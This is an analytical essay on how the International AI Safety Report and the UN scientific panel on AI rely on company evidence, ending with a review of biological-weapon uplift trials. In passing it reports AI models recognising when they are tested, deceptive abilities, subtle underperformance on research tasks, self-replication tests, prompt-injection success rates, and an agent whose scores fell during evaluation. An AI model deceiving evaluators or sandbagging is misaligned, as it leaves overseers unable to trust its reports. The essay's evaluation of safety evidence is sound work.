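A careful model card would do well on originality and influence, and badly on its treatment of other research. Influence is a poor guide to quality here, because a popular model's card will attract citations even if its tests are weak, and a sound paper published last month has had no time to attract any.

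None of the criteria concerns whether outsiders can get the data or whether the people who produced the source gain from its conclusion. The 2003 analysis of Tamiflu would probably have done well on most of the criteria, even though outsiders could not read most of its trials in full. A company paper about a private model can also do well on them, even if outsiders cannot get its data.

The interim report says that "research shows" the model Claude 3 approaching the performance of graduate-level experts on science questions, but it cites the same industry source for this claim as for Claude 3 itself. A reader who skipped the reference number would not guess that the evidence came from the model's own developer. The finding may well be right, and the report adds that the test was newer than the model's initial training, which reduces the chance that the model had memorised the answers.

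In January 2025 Bengio kept the six points but called them "indicators" instead of criteria. The new word is more accurate, because the writers were evidently willing to use sources that fell short on some of them. Neither edition's introduction explains how many a source has to meet. The introduction to the 2026 report omits the list and describes the evidence only as a broad range of scientific, technical and socioeconomic work. Its readers therefore have less help in working out why the writers trusted a source.

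### What the asterisks mark

Bengio and colleagues usefully mark some reference numbers with an asterisk, which they define at the start of the 2026 report's reference list. It means that a for-profit AI company published the source or that more than half of the source's authors work at such a company.

The asterisk marks a source's affiliation, regardless of whether the source was peer reviewed. The report puts one on a study of AI and the labour market that appeared in *Science*, and leaves it off many preprints by academics. This label is more practical than the mark for unreviewed sources that the IPCC rejected, because affiliation is usually easy to establish and readers can't learn it from a journal's name.

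The 2026 section on loss of control shows how far the writers depend on companies. It covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The section cites 81 sources, counting each once and including those in boxes, footnotes and captions. Fourteen of them (17%) have an asterisk: five of the 64 first cited in this section and nine of the 17 cited earlier in the report. Three of the 14 are system cards: one for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for its Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and one for OpenAI's GPT-5.

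That share understates the section's dependence on companies, because the 81 sources include philosophical arguments and historical warnings by Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, which no company needed to supply. In the passage on what researchers had learned since the previous edition, the report cites four sources for growing experimental evidence of deceptive abilities, such as telling a test from real use. Two have an asterisk. A third, on how AI systems that do research could subtly underperform, has none, although the reference list gives Anthropic as its publisher. So three of the four sources come from industry. Adding the missing asterisk would raise the section's total to 15, or 19%.

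The label also doesn't cover outside research that depends on a company's help. The report includes extracts from the step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o3 to show how a model can notice that it is being tested. OpenAI shows ordinary users only a summary of that reasoning, so the researchers who obtained the extracts needed more access than the public has. Their paper has no asterisk, and the definition requires one only if company staff make up most of its authors. A second mark for work that relied on special access would show readers which findings they could not easily repeat.

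Many readers will never see the asterisks, because the executive summary of the 2026 report has no reference numbers and busy officials are more likely to read it than the 50 or so pages of references at the back. Some sentences name the source of the evidence in words, which works better. Elsewhere in the opening pages, for instance, Bengio and colleagues attribute the evidence on AI in real cyberattacks to "security analyses by AI companies".

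### Company reviewers

The interim report names no company among those who commented on it. For the January 2025 report, the secretariat invited comments from industry and civil society. Bengio lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among the industry reviewers, but not OpenAI. By 2026 the list had grown to 18 organisations. It included OpenAI but no longer included Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the 2025 reviewers.

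Bengio and colleagues write that in the 2026 review, specialists read early drafts before a combined draft went to the companies, civil society groups and the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior academic advisers. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate", so companies could request changes but not require them.

The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the page that announced the first full edition, says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is an overstatement, because the same page describes the input from industry and civil society as valuable, and Bengio's foreword thanks the reviewers for making the report more comprehensive. Comments that had this effect influenced the content. It would be more accurate to say that companies had no veto, which the rules support.

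Company comments can help readers, since Anthropic's staff, for example, can spot a false statement about Claude faster than a professor can. But companies also have an interest in gentler wording about their products. Readers cannot tell which passages changed at a company's request, because the writers do not publish the comments. The 2024 rules call for an open process but do not require anyone to publish the comments and replies. The IPCC does publish them, and outsiders used its file of comments to reconstruct how the glacier error happened. Readers of the AI report would have no comparable record to search if a company had warned the writers about a similar mistake or talked them into one.

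Companies can also influence the report through its contributors. The Japanese government's nominee to the advisory panel, Hiroaki Kitano, works for Sony. Pascale Fung advised on the interim and 2025 reports before she took a job at Meta. The reports disclose both facts, as the rules on contributors' interests require, and neither person could control the text. Readers get better disclosure about these ties than about the reviewers' comments.

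### Eight weeks between the cut-off and publication

The first full report came out on 29 January 2025 and covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. In the eight weeks between those dates, OpenAI announced early test results for o3.

Bengio responded with a Chair's note of about two pages, placed ahead of the report's key findings. He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and had beaten many human experts on some of them. One result was a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He also cited R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, as evidence that the cost of this kind of reasoning was falling.

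In the note, Bengio asked readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote the risk assessments, but the note did not change the chapters that followed. He listed cyberattacks, biological attacks, labour markets, loss of control and energy use among the subjects that the results could affect. These subjects make up a large part of the report, and readers had no way to tell how much each assessment should change.

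To keep the report current, Bengio also had to accept weaker evidence. OpenAI had not released o3, so few people outside the company could test it, and Bengio acknowledged that there was no public information about how the model performed in the real world. An announcement of test scores contains little discussion of methods or objections, so it would do poorly on several of the report's own indicators of quality. Leaving out the results would still have been worse, because ministers at the Paris summit in February would have received an outdated account of what the best models could do. Putting the results in a signed and dated note, apart from the reviewed text, was a sensible way to include them.

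### How the later editions dealt with the delay

The team then began publishing more often. The First Key Update, in October 2025, covered progress in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, and new evidence on the risks. It came about nine months after Bengio's two-page note and discussed the advances he had described there more fully. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release from November, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely updates before the next full report.

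*Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and how companies manage risk. With 13 main writers and a narrower subject, its team could work faster than the team behind a full report. The listed contributors include the advisory panel and senior advisers but no company reviewers.

Much of the evidence in the International AI Safety Report still came from companies. The report said, for example, that three developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models after internal tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. The report could cite the companies' accounts, but readers could not repeat the tests.

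The November update also shows how the origin of company evidence can easily get lost. A prompt injection is an attack that uses specially written input to get around a model's safeguards. In the body of the update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the success rates of these attacks "as reported by AI developers" had fallen slightly, though attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. The chart's caption traces the figures, through an Anthropic document, to a study marked with an asterisk. The highlights at the front report the same finding with the words "tests show" and do not mention developers. A minister's adviser who read only the highlights would reasonably take it for an independent result.

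The same update says that at least 12 companies had published frameworks describing how they would test their most capable models and limit the dangers. The Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), a summary for Australian readers, adds that outsiders find these commitments difficult to verify. Anyone can count the frameworks using public documents, but checking whether a company follows its own framework usually requires access to the company.

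The February 2026 report uses evidence from before December 2025, which left a gap of about two months. To look beyond the cut-off, Bengio and colleagues included forecasts developed with the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress. Forecasts cannot replace measurements of new models, but they make readers less likely to treat the state of AI at the cut-off as permanent.

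Some of the evidence is older than the two-month gap before publication suggests. The section on loss of control charts how well models perform tasks they would need to copy themselves to other computers. The chart covers Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Even the newer model was more than eleven months old when the report appeared. The UK's AI Security Institute had published the results in 2025, and the writers then had to find, assess and review them.

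The section also relies on METR's original estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles every seven months. METR's 2026 update, which found faster growth since 2023, came too late for the report, which had concluded that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Three months after the report was published, METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. For readers in December 2026, the report's statements about what AI cannot do are a year old and are the ones most likely to be out of date.

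### The 2026 account of information asymmetries

The report's writers knew that companies held relevant information they could not see. In May 2024, Bengio noted that companies often deny independent auditors the direct access to models, and the information about data and methods, needed for a rigorous assessment. By 2026, the report listed this lack of information as one of four groups of challenges for policymakers, alongside gaps in scientific understanding, market failures and slow institutions. Bengio and colleagues write that developers do not disclose much of what they know about a model's training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the model's performance on internal tests.

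They discuss training data first. They accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep it private, but add that secrecy can also hide questionable practices, such as training on copyrighted work without a licence. The data matters for safety because it strongly affects what a model learns. They cite research in which filtering the training data kept a model from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. An auditor who cannot see the data cannot easily tell whether a developer has filtered it, or how well.

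Their other main concern is cost. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that figure has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that continues, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. No university can repeat an experiment on that scale to check a company's account of it. Companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they sell, so outside researchers may be studying a weaker model than the company's own staff use.

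When developers keep training details secret, outside estimates of how much computation they used are less accurate. The interim report includes a chart of such estimates for notable models, made by Epoch AI, a research group. Bengio reported that the estimates were probably accurate to within a factor of two, but only to within a factor of five for recent models whose developers had not disclosed the details, such as GPT-4. With a factor of five in either direction, the highest plausible figure is 25 times the lowest. Some governments have used training computation to decide which models need extra scrutiny, so an error of that size could lead them to misclassify a model.

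The 2026 report gives less attention to records of how people use AI, although the lack of such data comes up in several chapters. It lists limited access to usage data as an obstacle to studying AI's effects on human autonomy, and scarce data on adoption as an obstacle to studying its effects on jobs. The report's map of AI use around the world comes from Microsoft, which estimated use largely from anonymised records of Windows users and adjusted for differences in computer ownership and for use on phones. Almost nobody else could have produced such a map. The report marks the citation with an asterisk, and readers have to trust Microsoft's adjustments.

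The narrower scope of the 2026 edition makes the asymmetry more important. The 2025 report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The new one concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, because Bengio and colleagues think policymakers most need help where scientific understanding is most limited. This choice is reasonable and leaves other subjects to bodies such as the United Nations panel on AI. But outside researchers have much more trouble studying the abilities of a model that a company finished last month than studying biased outputs or copyright disputes, for which they can use older public models.

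The International AI Safety Report described some improvement. China, the European Union and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, though the report considered these too recent to show whether they would help in practice. More capable models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, had also given researchers more to study. Downloadable models are useful for research on how AI works in general, but studying them reveals little about the particular tests or incidents that a company with a closed model has kept private.

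### Confidential data and the case for open sources

The 2024 rules have no procedure for receiving confidential data from companies. They define the reports as syntheses of scientific literature. They make an exception to openness for government secrets but do not mention commercial ones. Under these rules, the only obvious ways for a company to have the writers consider a private result were to publish it or to mention it in a review comment and hope that the writers believed it.

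Relying on public sources is a serious weakness in an assessment of the most advanced AI. The secretariat's host, the AI Security Institute, tests companies' models before release, but the rules give it no way to share what it learns with the writers. A confidential channel might have helped in December 2024. OpenAI probably had some of the o3 results, or early signs of them, while Bengio's team was finishing its text. Even a private warning that a better model was coming could have led the writers to phrase their conclusions more cautiously, though OpenAI might not have given one weeks before a major announcement.

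The report's review process would make such a channel hard to run. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all comment on drafts, so any confidential result in a draft would reach its owner's competitors. The advisory panel includes a nominee from China, and until 2025 it also had one from the United States, so companies would worry about what each government might learn. The writers could keep private data out of the drafts that these reviewers see, but then the reviewers could not check conclusions that depended on it. The trusted intermediary that Pouget and colleagues propose would reduce the problem by giving the writers a filtered summary, though readers would still have to trust that summary.

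Using only public sources also has advantages. The report serves more than 30 countries and organisations, and few of those governments could get a frontier developer to share anything in confidence. With public sources, an official in Kenya or Chile can examine the same documents as one in London. Critics can find mistakes years later, as they did with the glacier claim, without needing a company's permission. Public sources also keep the writers independent of the companies. If they depended on private data, a developer could threaten to withdraw it before the next edition, and the writers might soften a finding without anyone outside noticing.

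However, a public document doesn't always include the evidence behind its claims. Anyone can download the GPT-5 system card, but not the full records of the tests that OpenAI describes in it. The Tamiflu reviewers were in a similar position when they had only Roche's pooled analysis. Because the report cites only public sources, readers can see what a company claimed, but they can check the claim only if the company has published enough detail or somebody else has tested the model.

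Someone outside the company has often checked its findings about released models. The International AI Safety Report says that leading models were starting to show reliable signs of knowing when they were being tested, and it cites the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside three sources without an asterisk. A reader who distrusts the companies can compare their results with the others. This is the report's best use of company evidence. It could do this more often by stating in the text, for each important finding that rests on a company's tests, whether anyone outside the company has found the same thing. For a model that only its developer has used, the answer would nearly always be no.

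## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses more subjects than the International AI Safety Report does. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, leads the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel warned about safety evidence that developers control, but also relied on such evidence for some of its newest findings.

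### The mandate in resolution 79/325

The UN General Assembly founded the panel through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not on behalf of a government or an employer. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They must produce one summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when they see a need. The reports should inform policy without prescribing it, and may not cover military AI.

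The resolution calls for assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and gives the panel no right to obtain company data. Developers do not have to answer the panel's questions, and there is no procedure for handling confidential documents. The closest provision lets the panel consult outside experts informally. A company engineer could warn the panel this way that a published result was out of date, but readers could not check what the engineer said.

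General Assembly resolutions do not bind companies, so the Assembly could not have ordered them to hand over data, but it could have asked governments to share what they learn from developers or set up a regular channel for industry. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025) recommended an industry advisory council to keep the panel up to date. It also proposed allowing up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The resolution includes neither the council nor the limit.

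Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures current. The resolution does not require anyone to publish these disclosures, and it does not specify who should act on them. The climate and biodiversity panels leave such rules to a plenary of member states. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

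### The panel's finding about safety tests

The members' terms began on 12 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. They first met in March and had about three months to write their report, because governments needed it for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI companies largely design their own safety evaluation methods. The law requires some disclosures, but government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The panel wrote that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, and nobody outside the company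 verifies them.

The panel cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the finding about tests. The two assessments therefore agree partly because one relies on the other, so government officials should not count them as separate confirmations. The finding is still credible because the companies' system cards describe tests that the companies designed and ran.

The panel also identified work that outsiders could do with more access. Some researchers train a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check this method on a closed model only if the developer lets them see that activity. The panel wanted researchers to track how models behave after release, partly through anonymised usage records from developers, but there is no common standard for analysing such records without exposing users.

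### How the report uses company evidence

The panel's most recent evidence came from companies. A two-page box on cyberattacks describes results from Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. The box cites an Anthropic announcement for the project behind these tests, and a post by Mozilla for the number of security bugs fixed in its Firefox browser. It gives no separate reference for its other four findings, which include the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws.

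Company evidence of this kind is stronger than a test score in one respect, because other programmers can examine a published software flaw and confirm that it is real. It is harder for them to confirm how much help the model had or how many false alarms it raised. Mozilla was well placed to count its own bug fixes, although it was working with Anthropic's model at the time.

The panel could have checked the Firefox figures more carefully. It reports that fixes rose from roughly 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, and calls this a 1,000% surge. A reader can calculate from those numbers, without any private data, that the increase was between 1,300% and 2,000%.

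flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a hostile post on a security blog, adds that the panel left out contrary evidence. In April the security company AISLE had reported reproducing some of Anthropic's showcase findings with eight models that anyone can download. The blog treats this as a refutation, which goes too far, because it is easier to recover a known flaw than to find an unknown one. But the panel describes its mandate as recording scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and this one was public before the report came out.

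The panel's evidence on the pace of progress is better sourced. One chart, adapted from the research group Epoch AI, uses public data from METR, which is not an AI developer, on the length of task that AI agents can complete. The chart gives a doubling time of 6.6 months before October 2024 and 4.6 months since. It was somewhat dated, because METR's own update earlier in 2026 had already put the recent doubling time at about three months, although the two estimates start from different dates.

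Preprints are also prominent. The reference list identifies ten of the 17 sources in the section on measuring AI as preprints and only four as journal or conference papers. At least two of the preprints come from frontier developers, one from OpenAI on how well models do paid work and one from Anthropic on analysing how customers use its models. The list shows the researchers' names but not their employers. The panel could easily mark company sources with asterisks, as the International AI Safety Report does.

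The panel allowed sensibly for delay when it used older published results. It cited a test in which AI agents beat human researchers on research engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour ones. It then noted that models had improved since, so readers should treat the results as a minimum. A minister can tell from this that the results probably understate what current models can do, but not by how much.

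### Which evidence gaps company data could narrow

Near the end of the report, the panel lists seven examples of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The table compares these areas with the data companies are likely to hold.

| Gap listed by the panel | Relevant company data | Could the data narrow the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether productivity gains on single tasks add up across an economy | Records of the tasks customers use AI for | Partly. Output and prices come from national statistics. |
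| Effects on jobs | AI use by occupation and type of business | Partly. Employers hold the records of hiring and pay. |
| Chemical and biological misuse by private groups | Tests of unreleased models, and blocked requests | A good deal, for what models can do. They reveal less about what people can do in a laboratory. |
| Energy, water and waste | Data centre meter readings and hardware records | A good deal, if companies measure in the same way. |
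| The global supply chain | Contracts with chip suppliers and data-labelling firms | Partly. Other companies run the mines and factories. |
| Whether governance measures work | Incident records and checks on internal safety policies | A good deal for company policies, less for national laws. |
| Effects on people and societies | Conversations with the same users over months | Partly. They do not record what users do afterwards. |

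Data on energy use is probably the easiest for companies to start sharing. The panel complains that nobody measures and reports AI's environmental effects in a standard way, and companies could supply meter readings without revealing how to build a model or defeat its safeguards. A competitor might use the figures to estimate a company's computing capacity, but reporting regional totals would reduce that risk.

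Usage records would help fill several gaps but raise harder privacy questions. The panel recommends that developers give national statistical offices more access, in a form that protects users. In a footnote, the panel says that several providers report hundreds of millions of users, but none publishes a comparable total across platforms. Adding up the companies' figures would count many people more than once.

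The panel's list is meant to guide further work, but it strangely omits developers' unpublished tests of their newest models, which the panel had complained about earlier. An official who read only the list might conclude that researchers had yet to produce any of the missing evidence, when companies already hold some of it.

Researchers can gather other evidence without developers' help. A thematic brief the panel released in November 2026 highlights the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Models perform worse and can be less safe in many languages. Local researchers can test public models for these problems, and they may well know better than the developer what a dangerous answer in Tigrinya looks like.

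### The dispute over independence

A week after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had not shown how it protects its independence. They noted that the panel had published no declarations of members' interests. It had named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their donations. The researchers said this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

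Their complaint about money is well founded. The resolution says that voluntary contributions should be public "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names without amounts only partly meets that standard. The resolution also encourages private companies to contribute, so a frontier developer could help pay for an assessment of its own industry. No developer was among the donors in July, but if one contributed later, readers would need to know how much it gave.

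Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Confidential declarations are therefore not unusual. A more serious weakness is that the AI panel has announced no committee to review them. The researchers asked for one, with rules on when a member must step aside. They also wanted the panel to show where members disagreed, since it reported only a broad consensus that no member had to endorse on every point.

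They were less convincing on the panel's sources. They called the evidence for its claims about AI abilities "developer-produced and developer-adjacent", and gave as an example the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete. That description fits the box on cyberattacks much better than it fits METR's measurements.

The critics also have connections, which the article discloses. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the article's publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account, and the critics are asking the panel for the same openness.

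The report already contained the UN's main defence of the panel's independence. Members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, and UN rules of conduct apply to them. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres called the panel "fully independent", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). But a promise to refuse instructions does not cover shareholdings, research grants or hopes of a future job.

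*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September. A conflict of interest gives readers a reason to check a judgement, but it does not prove that anyone distorted it. Still, publishing the declarations in July would have let readers learn about such ties from the panel instead of from a journalist.

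Some members also work in industry. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, for example, is a principal research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that applies AI to sustainability, humanitarian work and health, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. Someone inside a company may know which tests it runs, which published scores its engineers distrust and what data it could easily release. That knowledge is valuable because the panel has no right to company data, even if the member can only use it to suggest better questions.

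A panel member who works for an AI company may own its shares, depend on it for promotion, or have grown used to its way of seeing a problem. Confidentiality agreements make this bias worse, because they may let an employee repeat the company's good news but not its bad news. Excluding everyone with industry ties would deprive the panel of a lot of expertise. A better rule would let these members advise on all subjects but keep them from drafting passages about their employer or its close competitors.

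### A permanent forum and the November call

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called regular discussion between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical". Such discussions already happen at AI summits, in standards bodies and in the companies' own Frontier Model Forum, but the panel found these venues partial and irregular. It suggested a continuing UN forum, open to every country, as one promising option alongside them. Scientists could use the forum to ask developers for specific evidence and to report publicly when a company declined. Without these requests and reports, the forum would be another place for companies to present results they had chosen themselves.

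At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

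The transparency requirements matter most for the panel, because they could give it evidence that companies now withhold. The requirements would need the support of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. In September President Donald Trump gathered company executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

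The panel's next annual report is due before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The Dialogue is about six months before Guterres's deadline for the framework, so the panel will probably have to write the report without more data from developers unless they volunteer it.

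## Biological weapons risk: company tests and published trials

The United Nations panel lists chemical and biological misuse among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. Readers can compare company evidence with published research on one part of that subject, because Anthropic and a group of outside scientists ran similar experiments in 2025. Both tested whether AI helps novices (people with little training) do work that could lead to a biological weapon.

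In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would seriously help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar step in July. In a laboratory trial that outside scientists published in February 2026, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main task than novices without it.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. Researchers usually divide people at random into two groups and give both the same task. Everyone can use the internet, but only one group can use AI. Without random assignment, the people who chose AI might also be more skilled or determined, and researchers would mistake the effect of that skill or determination for an effect of AI.

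Anthropic compares its models with the internet because that is the alternative people can most easily use. A model adds little danger if it only explains what people could quickly find with a search engine.

Uplift can be a ratio or a difference, and the two can give very different impressions. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 6% succeed with it, the ratio is 3 but the difference is only four percentage points. Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed. In a control group of 50, 2% is one person, and a second success would halve the ratio.

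Testing the model alone on exam questions is much quicker. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an article for METR (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's researchers. But a high score does not show that a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or manage to apply a correct one.

### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

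Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes measures that make a model harder to misuse and harder to steal. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released with these protections. The company called the step "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI, 2025).

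In the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial with groups of 8–10 people, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet. Other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%.

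Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that the risk would remain acceptable at an uplift of 2.8 or less, and that an uplift of 5, or a difference of 80 percentage points, would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger.

That was sensible, because such a small trial cannot distinguish 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points either way for both averages but does not explain how it calculated the margin. At the extremes of those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or higher than 6.

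The trial could not have reached either upper threshold, however capable the model was, because the control group scored 25%. Even if everyone using Claude had scored perfectly, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 75 points.

Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Opus 4 over three days and found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. The model exceeded Anthropic's threshold for concern on one of two long, computer-based virology tasks. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well below Anthropic's threshold of 27.

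Anthropic states in the card that it withholds some thresholds and results because they are sensitive, although it gives the full assessment to its outside testing partners. It also leaves out harmless details that readers need, namely the exact size of each group and whether Deloitte's graders knew which plans had AI help. A grader who knew might have unintentionally scored those plans more generously.

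### OpenAI's decision in July 2025

OpenAI's policy has a "High" category for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI put its new agent in that category while admitting that it did not have "definitive evidence" of such an ability. It reasoned that earlier models had been close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it.

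The biological tests in OpenAI's overview either measure the agent alone or record experts' opinions of it. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all beat the human average of 40%. On a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, it did better than earlier models but worse than the typical scientist with a PhD. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version with its safeguards removed. They thought it could most help people who already had laboratory experience. They said novices would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months.

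While staff from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio were working through their questions, the agent apparently began to answer after a few seconds instead of carrying out long searches. Its scores on those questions fell below o3's. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, because an assessor who saw only the scores would have thought the agent weaker than it was.

OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report but withheld details that could help an attacker. Keeping some test questions private also stopped models from learning the answers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it put the reasoning version in the same category, again without definitive evidence.

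Human trials were uncommon among AI developers as of July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six.

### The open laboratory trial

The laboratory trial began about a month after Anthropic's decision. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ("LLM" stands for large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots).

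Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent making a virus in a laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices.

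The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, so they could not choose a more favorable one later. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed those from different groups together, and the people who judged the samples did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

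Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also broke four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. They then combined all five tasks in a model they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

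Participants found AI less useful than its exam scores might suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The AI group became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that the models were helping, while the internet group grew more convinced that AI would have helped them.

The result surprised experts and people with strong forecasting records, who had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. The forecasters also said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

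One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own safety body. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication, but neither had authority over the design. Hong and colleagues disclose these ties to industry, which are weaker than when a company tests its own product.

The trial's main weakness as evidence for decisions was that it was slow. It took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to the co-author's essay for METR. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the researchers gave the AI group two of them partway through. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4 before a trial like this could have produced a result.

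### Later evidence from 2026

Novices gained much more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biosecurity questions, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the participants were not using the models' full abilities.

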